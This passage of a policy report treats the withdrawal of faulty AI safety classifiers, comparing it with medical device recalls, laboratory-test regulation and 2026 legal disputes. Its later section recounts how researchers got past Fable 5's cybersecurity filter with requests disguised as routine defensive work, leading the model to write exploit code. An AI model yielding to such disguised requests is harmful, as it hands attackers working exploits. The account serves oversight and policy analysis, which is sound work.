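
In device recalls, public warnings are for urgent cases when other ways of stopping use seem inadequate. For a serious fault in a downloadable filter, developers should normally issue a public warning.

Deleting the official download would stop some new use, but it could also send people to copies that carry no warning. Keeping the download page up, with a warning and a link to the successor, is usually better. A built-in expiry date that disables the classifier would be dangerous because some users' models would then run unguarded. A classifier that keeps working but displays a warning after that date would be safer.

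### How Theranos corrected past results

Withdrawing a faulty test does not correct the results it has already produced. Re-examining those results is called lookback, and the blood-testing company Theranos had to do it on a large scale.

Theranos designed its Edison machine to test blood from a pinprick. In May 2016, KFF Health News' *Theranos Issues Tens Of Thousands Of Corrected Blood Test Reports* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had voided every Edison result from 2014 and 2015. Theranos had told the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which oversees US laboratories. A company spokeswoman confirmed the decision to Fortune, according to Huddleston's *Theranos Has Thrown Out Two Years of Blood-Test Results* (2016).

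Theranos sent doctors and patients tens of thousands of corrected reports, some voiding a result and others revising it. Huddleston reports that the corrections covered tests run on the company's Edison machine and on other laboratory machines, while CBS News' *If you got a Theranos "voided" test, contact your doctor* attributes them all to the Edison. Patients with a voided result could take a new test or get a refund. The company said that patients with a revised result did not need another test.

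A new test had limited value because many of the voided results were for estrogen and testosterone levels in earlier years, which blood drawn in 2016 could not show. Other corrections came too late to matter. One doctor had already sent a patient to an emergency room because of an abnormally high result that Theranos later revised to normal.

The company had reportedly stopped using the Edison in June 2015, so doctors may have kept relying on its results for most of a year. The spokeswoman declined to say how many results Theranos had voided or revised, and said it had "no indication" that any patient had come to harm. That is weak evidence of safety, as is a lack of complaints about a filter. She also called the decision voluntary, but regulators had already found that the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy and had proposed banning the company's two leaders from the business.

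### Looking back at a filter's decisions

Stored requests do not change, so a classifier developer can run a better filter over exactly the text that the old one judged. Theranos could not do the equivalent with a new blood sample.

In the earlier example, a filter for malicious software passed its Spanish test on March 10 and failed in April, and the developer restricted the model on April 13. The lookback should start on March 10, because the decline could have begun the next day. Suppose the service received three million Spanish requests in that period, 300 of them harmful. At a sensitivity of 88%, the filter would have missed about 36. A stronger model that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests would give reviewers about 3,000 of them to read, which would take about 50 hours at a minute each. It would probably still miss some of the 36.

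The developer can't take back an answer a user has already received. It can review the user's account, report serious cases to the authorities and warn anyone the answer put at risk. It can also add the missed requests to its tests.

If the filter flagged too much, the developer has to look for people it treated unfairly. It should list every account that it closed or restricted because of the filter's flags and rescan the flagged requests with the new filter. If the new filter clears an account's requests, the developer should restore the account, delete the flags from its history and tell the user. If the text of the requests no longer exists, nobody can check whether the flags were right, so the developer should restore the account unless other evidence supports the closure or restriction. For the most dangerous topics, it could first require the user to verify their identity.

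Customers have to review their own past decisions that relied on the classifier. When OpenAI withdrew its detector of AI-written text, for example, only the teachers who had used it knew which students they had accused. The developer can still tell customers which dates and versions were affected and urge them to reopen the cases involved.

How long a developer keeps data determines how far back it can look. Suppose it deletes requests after 30 days. If it suspends deletion on April 10, the day of the first low test result, it still has everything since March 11. Waiting until April 24 would lose the requests from March 11 through March 24. The developer should therefore suspend deletion at the first warning, even though the warning may turn out to be false.

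Keeping everything for years would let a developer look further back, but nearly all of the stored conversations would be harmless and many would be private. According to the course chapter on decommissioning, EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, though other laws sometimes require a company to keep certain records. A developer can limit the suspension to the affected language and topic and give it an end date. It could also delete the text after 30 days but, if the law allows, keep each request's score, filter version and account number for a year. It could then still identify the accounts that a faulty version had flagged, but it could not rescan the deleted text.

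### Keeping records and closing

During a recall, the FDA asks the maker for a progress report, generally every two to four weeks. The contents, listed in eCFR's *Recall status reports*, include how many customers the maker has notified, how many have replied and what the effectiveness checks found. A classifier developer can keep the same counts and add the share of the lookback it has completed. When the FDA closes a serious recall, its staff record the root cause, what happened to the product and what the maker has done to prevent a repeat.

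The developer should keep a working copy of the retired filter, with its thresholds, its rules on harmful content and its final test results. Without these, the developer couldn't explain an old decision to a user who appeals. It also needs to restrict access to the copy, because a trained model can retain personal information from its training data.

The FDA distinguishes between a completed recall and a terminated one. A recall is complete when the maker has corrected the product or recovered all the units it could reasonably expect to recover. The FDA terminates it later, after deciding that the maker has made all reasonable efforts. The agency aims to do so within three months of completion. GAO found that the FDA missed this goal in 74% of cases among recalls begun in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, even counting three months generously as 90 business days. For Class I recalls, the average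 wait was 263 business days, or about a year. One industry group told GAO that patients may avoid a useful device because its recall still appears to be open.

A classifier developer can avoid such delays by writing the conditions for closure into its withdrawal plan. It could require that the replacement has passed its first monthly check, that the lookback is finished, and that every customer has either confirmed the switch or failed to answer three messages and a call. Someone outside the filter team should then have ten working days to approve the closure or list what is missing. The developer can never confirm that every copy of a downloadable filter is out of use, so the warning should stay on the download page after the withdrawal closes.

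## What the dispute over laboratory-developed tests shows

Many of the classifiers that guard leading models are used only by the company that built them. US medical law has a similar category, the laboratory-developed test, which a laboratory designs and uses itself instead of selling it as a kit. For decades the FDA regulated kits and mostly left these tests alone. In 2024 it tried to bring them under the same rules, and in 2025 a federal court stopped it. Both sides' arguments bear on whether a classifier that a developer keeps in-house needs as much outside oversight as one it sells or releases.

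### Kits, laboratory tests and filters

A test kit is a medical device, so its maker has to follow the FDA's device rules, which can include review before sale. Examples of laboratory-developed tests include some COVID-19 tests, genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Laboratories answer mainly to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces the 1988 law known as CLIA. According to Papagiannopoulos's *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, CLIA requires every clinical laboratory to be certified, and any laboratory that develops complex tests to have a director who is a physician or has a relevant doctorate. It also requires regular inspections and, several times a year, proficiency tests in which the laboratory analyzes samples whose correct results the examiners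 already know.

These checks mostly concern analytical validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. CLIA does not address clinical validity, which is whether the result accurately reflects the patient's health. A laboratory could measure a protein accurately and still mislead patients if the protein has nothing to do with the disease. Likewise, a filter could detect every mention of a dangerous virus and still be useless for telling a weapons project from a vaccine project.

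The medical categories match three kinds of filter fairly well.

| Filter | Nearest medical counterpart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable filter, such as Llama Guard | Test kit | Other people run it, out of the maker's sight |
| Hosted filter, such as Perspective API | Test that outside doctors order from a central laboratory | Customers send in material and get a result back, but never hold the tool |
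| Filter inside the developer's own service | Test that a hospital laboratory runs on the hospital's own patients | One organization builds the tool, runs it and acts on the result |

A hosted filter is a commercial product, but in this comparison it belongs with the laboratory tests, because its developer still runs it and can change it centrally.

When Congress created the modern device rules in 1976, laboratory-developed tests were typically done by hand, in small numbers, within one hospital. The people who built a test also ran it and could talk to the doctor who ordered it. Some of today's tests are automated and marketed nationwide by central laboratories, so an error can affect far more people. A filter inside a popular AI service is a more extreme case, because one company runs it but it may screen millions of requests a day. Where a tool runs is therefore a good guide to who can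 repair it, but a poor one to how much harm it could do.

Treating the two categories differently also gives companies a reason to choose the more lightly regulated one. During the decades when the FDA mostly did not regulate laboratory-developed tests, laboratories offered some tests under that label even though they had not designed, made and used them within a single laboratory. If a law covered only filters that developers distribute, some developers would host their filters instead. Hosted filters are easier to withdraw if they work badly, but harder for outsiders to examine.

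### The rule of 2024 and the ruling of 2025

The FDA maintained that it had always had the power to regulate laboratory-developed tests but had chosen not to use it. The agency said it had claimed this power since 1977, but the court later found no such claim before 1992. In 2014 the FDA proposed to start regulating the tests. It dropped the plan in 2017 so that Congress could legislate, but Congress passed none of the several bills it considered.

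On May 6, 2024, the FDA issued a final rule that added a few words to its definition of diagnostic products to make clear that they count as devices even when a laboratory makes them. The FDA (2024) described the policy as phasing out its general practice of not enforcing device rules against these tests. Over four years, laboratories would have had to start reporting injuries, registering their tests, meeting labeling rules and, for many tests, obtaining review before use.

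The American Clinical Laboratory Association, the Association for Molecular Pathology and other plaintiffs sued over the rule. On March 31, 2025, Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck it down nationwide.

The judge began with the legal definition of a device, which lists things such as instruments, machines and implants. He read all of these as physical objects and concluded that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service. He pointed out that a radiologist who reads an X-ray relies on a device, but the reading is not itself a device. The FDA had argued that the chemicals and instruments used in a test together form a "test system", which is a device no matter who assembles it. The judge replied that, by this reasoning, nearly every medical procedure would count as manufacturing a device.

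He also reasoned that if the FDA had been able to regulate laboratory tests since 1976, Congress would have had little reason to pass CLIA, a separate law for laboratories, in 1988. The FDA answered that CLIA covers how well laboratories perform tests, while device law covers how well the tests are designed. Finally, breaking device law can be a crime, so on the FDA's reading tens of thousands of laboratory professionals had been breaking the law for decades.

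The judge ruled that the FDA had no legal authority to issue the rule, so he did not decide whether the rule was reasonable or whether laboratory-developed tests are accurate. The ruling is therefore not evidence that tools used in-house are safe without outside review.

The government did not appeal. The FDA formally removed the rule on September 19, 2025, according to the agency's chronology, *Laboratory Developed Tests*. The FDA still claims authority over kits, test components and some software, according to Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA*. The law firm expects the agency to use that authority narrowly, partly because the FDA may be wary of another lawsuit.

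Safety classifiers could raise a harder version of the same dispute. A downloadable filter is commercially a product but not a physical object, so a law written for "devices" or "products" could leave courts to decide whether it covers the filter. A legislature that wants an authority to oversee classifiers should name them in the law and state whether the law covers those that a developer runs only for itself.

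### The FDA's case

The FDA's best argument, made in its brief, was that a test without clinical validity gives no useful diagnostic information, no matter how skilled the people performing it are. Papagiannopoulos notes that with the rule gone, no federal regulator checks clinical validity for most laboratory-developed tests.

In its 2024 announcement, reproduced in AZBio's *FDA Takes Action Aimed at Helping to Ensure the Safety and Effectiveness*, the FDA cited many potentially inaccurate tests that had harmed or may have harmed patients, including tests for choosing cancer treatments and diagnosing COVID-19. The agency drew this evidence from published studies, its own reviews, news articles and class-action lawsuits.

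Prenatal screening for rare genetic disorders is the most disputed example. In April 2022 the FDA warned that these tests, which it had not reviewed, could give false results, and that some patients had made critical decisions without a confirming test. Part of the problem is that the disorders are so rare. Suppose a disorder affects one pregnancy in 5,000, and a test detects 95% of affected pregnancies and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million pregnancies, it would correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag about 1,000. Only 16% of the positive results would be right, yet a laboratory could truthfully advertise that the test clears 99.9% of unaffected pregnancies.

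A defender of such a test can fairly answer that it is meant for screening and that doctors should confirm a positive result before anyone acts on it. This defends the technology better than it defends a laboratory that does not tell doctors how often a positive result is wrong. An outside reviewer could require the laboratory to disclose that rate.

### The laboratories' case

Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that some of the examples on the FDA's list were tests that laboratories had submitted to the agency, which then rejected them or had them revised. These examples show that review can catch faulty tests, but not that faulty tests were reaching patients. The objection does not apply to the other examples, which came from outside the agency's reviews.

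The laboratories also have evidence that their tests perform well. In a September letter to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) wrote that laboratory-developed molecular tests had performed excellently in proficiency testing for a decade or more. The letter cites research comparing these tests with FDA-approved ones and measuring agreement between laboratories.

Neither side's evidence settles how common bad tests are. The FDA estimated that the rule would initially have affected 79,114 tests, so even a hundred proven failures would be about 0.1% of them. But nobody has examined most of the others closely enough to know how many fail. Proficiency surveys cover the substances that laboratories commonly test for, and rare or new tests are the most likely to go wrong unnoticed. Like planted cases for a classifier, the surveys cover only problems that the examiners thought to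 include.

The laboratories have a stronger argument about access to testing. ADLM, a professional society for laboratory medicine, says laboratories often use their own tests when no suitable commercial test exists, such as for rare diseases. If a laboratory dropped such a test because compliance was too expensive, its patients might have no test at all.

The rule would have cost $1.29 billion to $1.37 billion a year over 20 years, according to an FDA estimate reported by MedTech Dive. Compliance by laboratories made up more than $1 billion of that, an average of at least $850,000 a year for each of the 1,181 laboratories initially affected. A national company can spread that cost over millions of tests, but a small hospital cannot. The American Hospital Association said the device rules would probably lead many hospital laboratories, particularly small ones, to stop offering safe and effective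 tests. The association is an interested party, but the FDA also accepted that the rule might raise prices and leave laboratories with less money to develop and improve tests. The FDA also counted benefits to patients from avoiding faulty tests, so the cost alone does not show that the rule was a bad idea.

The FDA had tried to limit the loss of access. Under the rule, it intended not to enforce some requirements for tests that were already in use and changed only in limited ways, or for tests that a health system ran to meet an unmet need. In principle, these exemptions addressed much of the concern about access, but they were not binding, so a hospital deciding whether to keep a test could not be sure they would last.

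The laboratories' other main argument is that they should be able to change a test as soon as medical knowledge changes. The exemption for existing tests would have discouraged this, since a large enough change could have ended a test's exemption. The argument for speed is even stronger for safety classifiers, because a developer that finds a bypass should not have to wait months for permission to block it. A change control plan approved in advance can remove most of that delay, but somebody still has to check that the quick changes worked.

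Both systems have let serious faults through. Theranos ran its Edison machines in a laboratory subject to CLIA, and the FDA had cleared the LeadCare tests. Review before use depends on what the maker discloses, and inspecting the laboratory may not reveal that the test itself is faulty.

### What happened with COVID-19 antibody tests

From mid-March to early May 2020, the US FDA allowed companies to sell over 180 antibody tests without federal review, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA names 28 antibody tests to be taken off the market*. These tests check the blood for signs of a past infection. Companies had to notify the agency, check their own tests and state on the label that the FDA had not authorized them. The agency then reversed the policy.

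On May 4 the FDA gave companies with tests on the market ten days to apply for emergency authorization. On May 21 it published an initial list of 28 tests that it expected companies to stop selling. By then it had authorized 12 tests.

According to CDC's *FDA Removes Several COVID-19 Antibody Tests and Provides Additional Information* (2020), tests were put on the list either because the manufacturer had withdrawn them or because they had neither an authorization nor a pending application. Poor performance was not an official reason, so the 28 entries are not a count of bad tests.

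Some companies' reasons for leaving are weak evidence about their tests' accuracy. BioMedomics and its distributor BD stopped offering their rapid test and started preparing a newer version for review. Diazyme had already stopped selling its rapid test and applied for authorization of a different kind of antibody test. Other companies may have known their test would fail or decided that applying was too much trouble.

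The FDA later used two labels for tests that companies had sold under the emergency policy but should no longer distribute. It defined both labels in its published results of federal laboratory tests.

| What happened | FDA label | What it suggests about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer withdrew the test | Voluntarily withdrawn | Little, unless the manufacturer explains why |
| The manufacturer did not apply within a reasonable time | Removed | Little, though a maker with good results had more reason to apply |
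| The FDA decided not to authorize the test | Removed | More, though the evidence may have been inadequate rather than bad |

The label "removed" covers both missing applications and refusals, so readers cannot tell from it alone how many tests failed on their merits. An authority that lists withdrawn classifiers should record the reason for each withdrawal, because customers need it to decide how quickly to switch.

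Federal laboratories also tested many of the kits on small panels, usually of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. An Abbott test detected antibodies in 27 of 30 positive samples, a sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 74% to 97%. One batch of another company's test detected 28 of 30 positive samples on one panel and 26 of 30 on another. The FDA warned that the samples were not randomly selected and that the results might not reflect performance in ordinary use.

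Even authorized tests could mislead people. Biohit's antibody test correctly identified 29 of 30 positive samples and 76 of 80 negative ones. The FDA calculated that if 5% of the people tested had antibodies, only about half of the test's positive results would be right. Authorization meant that the agency judged the known and potential benefits to outweigh the risks, not that a positive result was probably correct.

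The episode is therefore weaker evidence for review than it appears from the number 28. The rules changed for every company at once, which left no comparison group, and nobody had measured test accuracy across the whole market beforehand. The tests on the list were also commercial products, so the episode provides little evidence about laboratories that develop tests for their own use.

The dispute shows that an authority can remove products from a market quickly by requiring evidence. The FDA did not have to prove that any of the 28 tests was faulty. It set a deadline, and companies that did not meet it had to withdraw their tests. Investigating the more than 180 tests on sale one by one would have taken much longer. But a short deadline may also force out good tests from small companies.

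### The Enhancing CLIA Act

In May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, introduced a bill that tries to combine the two sides' positions. The *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (H.R. 8890) would confirm that laboratory-developed tests are not devices and leave them under CLIA. It would also require each test used on patients to have a reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity. Most of its new requirements would start two years after enactment.

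Under the bill, laboratories could use a test without prior approval, but they would need documented evidence of its clinical validity. That evidence could be a formal study, published literature, or case histories. The bill sets no minimum accuracy.

The bill keeps the distinction between services and products. A testing protocol that a laboratory sells to unrelated laboratories would not count as a laboratory-developed test. But Covington notes that a laboratory's analysis of a patient's digital data could count as one, even if it used only an algorithm. So a company could face different regulators for the same algorithm, depending on whether it sold the algorithm or ran it in its own laboratory.

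The bill would require each laboratory to submit the purpose of its tests and a summary of their performance to a central database. ASCP's *New Legislation Clarifies CMS Authority Over Laboratory Developed Tests* (2026), from a society of pathologists, describes the database as public. However, the bill requires a public website but provides only that access "may include" the laboratories' submissions and error reports.

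A laboratory would have five calendar days to report a wrong result that appeared to have caused a death or that suggested an imminent threat to public health. It would report other serious harm quarterly, by the end of the following quarter, so a laboratory that learned of a permanent injury on January 1 could wait until June 30. If it knew of no serious harm and saw no such threat, it would not have to report the wrong result. A classifier developer that followed the same rule would rarely report anything, because it seldom learns what happens after a harmful request gets through.

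CMS could order a laboratory to stop performing a test that did not meet the standard, but it would first have to send a written request that set out specific scientific concerns based on credible and verifiable information.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The laboratory answers the request | 45 days |
| CMS reviews the answer | 45 days |
| If CMS thinks the laboratory can fix the problem, the laboratory submits evidence that it has | 60 days |
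| CMS makes a final decision | 30 days |

The process could take 180 days, and the laboratory could keep performing the test until the end unless regulators used their other powers under CLIA. If CMS saw no prospect of a prompt fix, or had already raised a similar concern about the test, it could skip the last two steps and finish in 90 days. A laboratory that wanted to resume the test would need an approved outside reviewer to confirm that it met the standard, and CMS would then have 30 days to respond.

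These periods are far too long for a safety classifier. In the earlier example of a filter whose sensitivity fell from 95% to 80%, the chance of at least one serious harm would reach 74% after 90 days and 93% after 180.

The bill would also give laboratories an incentive to seek outside review. A laboratory could ask the FDA or another approved third party to confirm that a test met the standard, and the reviewer would have 60 days to decide. If the reviewer confirmed the test, CMS could no longer use the stop procedure against it for the confirmed purposes. Tests approved by New York State would get the same protection automatically.

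This is a sensible trade at the start, because it encourages laboratories to have tests checked without forcing every hospital to wait for permission. But the confirmation normally does not expire, so if the test got worse three years later, CMS would have lost its simplest way to stop it. A filter can get worse within weeks, so this kind of protection should last only a few months, and should end sooner if the filter fails a later test.

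The bill also lets laboratories keep some failures quiet. If a reviewer made a final finding that a test would probably cause serious harm, the reviewer would not tell CMS as long as the laboratory stopped the test within ten days and informed the reviewer. This may persuade laboratories to submit doubtful tests, since an unfavorable finding would not immediately bring in the regulator. But patients who had already received wrong results might never find out, and the laboratory could later take the test to a different reviewer. A similar arrangement for classifiers should require the developer to tell affected customers and begin a lookback.

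The bill's prospects are poor. In June 2026, Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) reported that it had no cosponsors and no companion bill in the Senate, and that Dunn was retiring at the end of the year. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, though another member could reintroduce it.

In July, CMS asked for comments on updating its CLIA regulations, including how laboratories should validate their own tests, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations*. Comments closed on September 14. In *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, Sundling (2026), a pathologist, writes that the pathologists' society expects CMS to propose a deregulatory rule next, and argues that weaker rules could lead to more misdiagnoses.

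### Where the comparison with AI filters fails

The most important difference is that people try to defeat safety classifiers. A virus can mutate so that a test misses it, but nobody directs the mutations toward the test's weak points. Publishing a laboratory test's miss rate does not make the disease harder to detect, whereas a filter's sensitivity to the requests that matter most can collapse the same day someone publishes a working bypass.

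Evidence about a classifier therefore goes out of date much faster. From April 2020 to the summer of 2021, federal laboratories could use frozen blood samples to compare antibody tests. An authority could likewise test every company's classifier on one set of requests, but it would have to keep the set secret and replace much of it for each round of testing.

Errors also harm different people in the two cases. A wrong test result usually harms the patient, though a missed infection can also spread to others. The patient and the doctor therefore both want an accurate test, and either may notice an error. When a safety classifier misses a harmful request, the user gets what they asked for, and the victim may be someone who has never used the model. Laboratories can plausibly argue that their duty to patients keeps standards high. A classifier developer has a similar reason to reduce false positives,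 which annoy its customers, but much less reason to look for misses.

The argument about access does not carry over directly to safety classifiers. Patients lose access to a test when a laboratory stops offering it, but users lose nothing when a developer switches off a classifier, unless the developer also restricts or withdraws the model. An authority that orders a classifier out of service therefore also has to decide what should happen to the model.

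Software is also much quicker to replace than a laboratory test. A developer can install a new version of its own filter within hours, or return to an old one, while a hospital that drops a rare test may have nothing to offer in its place. This weakens the case for letting a faulty filter run while officials and the developer correspond. An order against one version would also usually come too late, because a filter updated weekly would go through about 25 more versions by the end of the bill's 180 days. Any order should apply to the performance claim, so that the developer cannot escape it by releasing a new version that is no better.

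Replacing a classifier quickly is also risky, because a bad update can reach every user within hours, while a faulty batch of test kits reaches only the people who bought it. Downloadable filters are the exception, because their developers cannot recall them.

The laboratories that defeated the FDA's rule are still regulated under CLIA, which requires certificates, inspections and regular proficiency tests. Developers that run their own classifiers have no comparable oversight. Under California's SB 53 and similar laws, no authority sends them test cases several times a year to check whether their filters still work. A developer that cites the laboratories' victory as a reason to leave its own filters alone should first be willing to accept a system like CLIA.

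## Whether withdrawal should be voluntary or mandated

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline after hearing that researchers had bypassed its cybersecurity filter. This was apparently the first time the government had done so to a commercial AI product, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). No law or published standard specified how badly a filter had to fail before the government could do this, so Anthropic and the officials were arguing about how serious the failure was and who should judge it while the public was already using the model.

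### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Government bodies, outside firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of prohibited help, but the UK AI Security Institute developed a partial one within a few hours.

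Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got past the filter with requests that resembled routine defensive work. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including other companies'.

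| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from the Commerce Department imposes export controls on both models |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has suspended both models for all users |
| June 14 | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks |
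| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets a group of about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

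The bypass alone doesn't easily explain the order, because the order also covered Mythos 5. Vetted cyber defenders use that version with some cybersecurity safeguards already removed, so a way around Fable 5's filter gives them little they don't have. Officials may have had other concerns. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the bypass. The National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. It was also using Mythos, and the order affected its access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

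### What each side said

The officials said they spent hours on the morning of June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and issued the order only when this failed. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or take the model down. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also says the vulnerabilities Anthropic had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic's later tests on weaker models supported this.

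In both accounts, officials asked for a withdrawal and Anthropic did not agree to one before the letter arrived. The accounts differ on how serious the flaw was and whether Anthropic had enough information to fix it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the findings. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

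The government's best argument is that a bypass is more worrying when the model behind the filter is stronger. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. A technique that produces something harmless on one target might also produce something dangerous on another. Anthropic answers that this technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models. In its announcement, the company does not describe how widely its staff tried the technique on other requests, evidence that would settle the point.

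Accounts of what government testers concluded also differ. A US official told Axios that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, and that the company then made more. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but the first repair left variants of this bypass open. Neither account includes figures. If CAISI rated the old safeguards that highly, the case for keeping the model offline for 18 days is weaker.

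The retrained filter's success rate of over 99% applies to one known technique and does not measure how well the filter detects new ones. The filter also produced more false positives during ordinary coding, probably because the bypass had looked so much like ordinary work.

Customers were already unhappy about such interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it let users search for software vulnerabilities but still blocked them from developing exploits. So about two months after the controls ended, Anthropic permitted most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained through a bypass. This fits Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, though the company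 again made the judgment itself.

### The order's legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export license. The department had often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but export lawyers writing in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considered the breadth of this order unprecedented.

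The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The order covered foreign nationals from every country, which is much broader than the second power suggests.

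A more basic difficulty is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

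Commerce could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. People can also, with effort, work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

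Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favorable to the government. Writing before the letter became public, he called the legal framework "facially plausible", partly because export law might cover dangerous answers as information needed to develop or use cyberweapons. But under that reading, a ban on all foreign access would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which was the point in dispute. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

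The customer who sued on June 23 argued that the government had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls in a letter of June 30, relying on Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

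### Existing powers to force a withdrawal

Other authorities can also force products off the market, usually with more limits on how they do it.

| Authority | What it can order | What it has to show | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for medical devices | An end to distribution and use, then a recall | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | A hearing within 10 days of the first order |
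| European Commission, for general-purpose AI models | Repair, restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | That the measure is necessary, for example to make the provider comply with the AI Act | A right to respond, and review by the EU courts |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An end to false claims, and in some cases to use of the tool | A deceptive or unfair practice | A settlement or a court case |
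| Commerce Department, under export law | A license requirement | Its own finding of a security risk | None before the order takes effect |
| California and New York, under their AI safety laws | Fines | A breach of duties such as reporting | A court case |

The FDA seldom orders a device recall because makers nearly always start one themselves. They have strong reasons to, since the FDA can also warn the public, seize products and go to court. By law, the FDA may not require hospitals to give up a device when removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it in use. An authority that can order a safety classifier withdrawn needs the same limit.

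The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requiring these measures, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. These powers apply to models, so they suit a case like Fable 5 better than one involving a filter that another company sells separately.

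The FTC has acted against companies that sell detection tools, but mostly over their claims about the tools. In November 2024 it accused Evolv Technologies of overstating how well its AI-powered scanners found weapons in schools. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. Under the settlement, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it could keep selling the scanners.

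In 2025 the FTC brought a similar case against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the detector was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. Workado could keep offering the detector, but the FTC's order barred it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and required it to notify eligible customers.

The FTC went further in December 2023, when a settlement banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years. The company's system had wrongly flagged thousands of customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC accused Rite Aid of treating customers unfairly as well as breaking promises, so the agency can sometimes stop the use of a tool, though it usually acts long after the harm.

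Cases about false claims also require the company to have made a claim. A developer whose classifier has a true sensitivity of 70% takes more legal risk by publishing a minimum of 90% than by publishing nothing. A law that relies on this kind of enforcement should therefore require developers to publish a performance claim.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act lets the state order a model or filter out of service. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and let the attorney general seek a court injunction, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 does require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer wrote a withdrawal criterion into its framework, the state could fine it for ignoring that criterion, which gives developers a reason to leave such criteria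 out.

### What developers have promised

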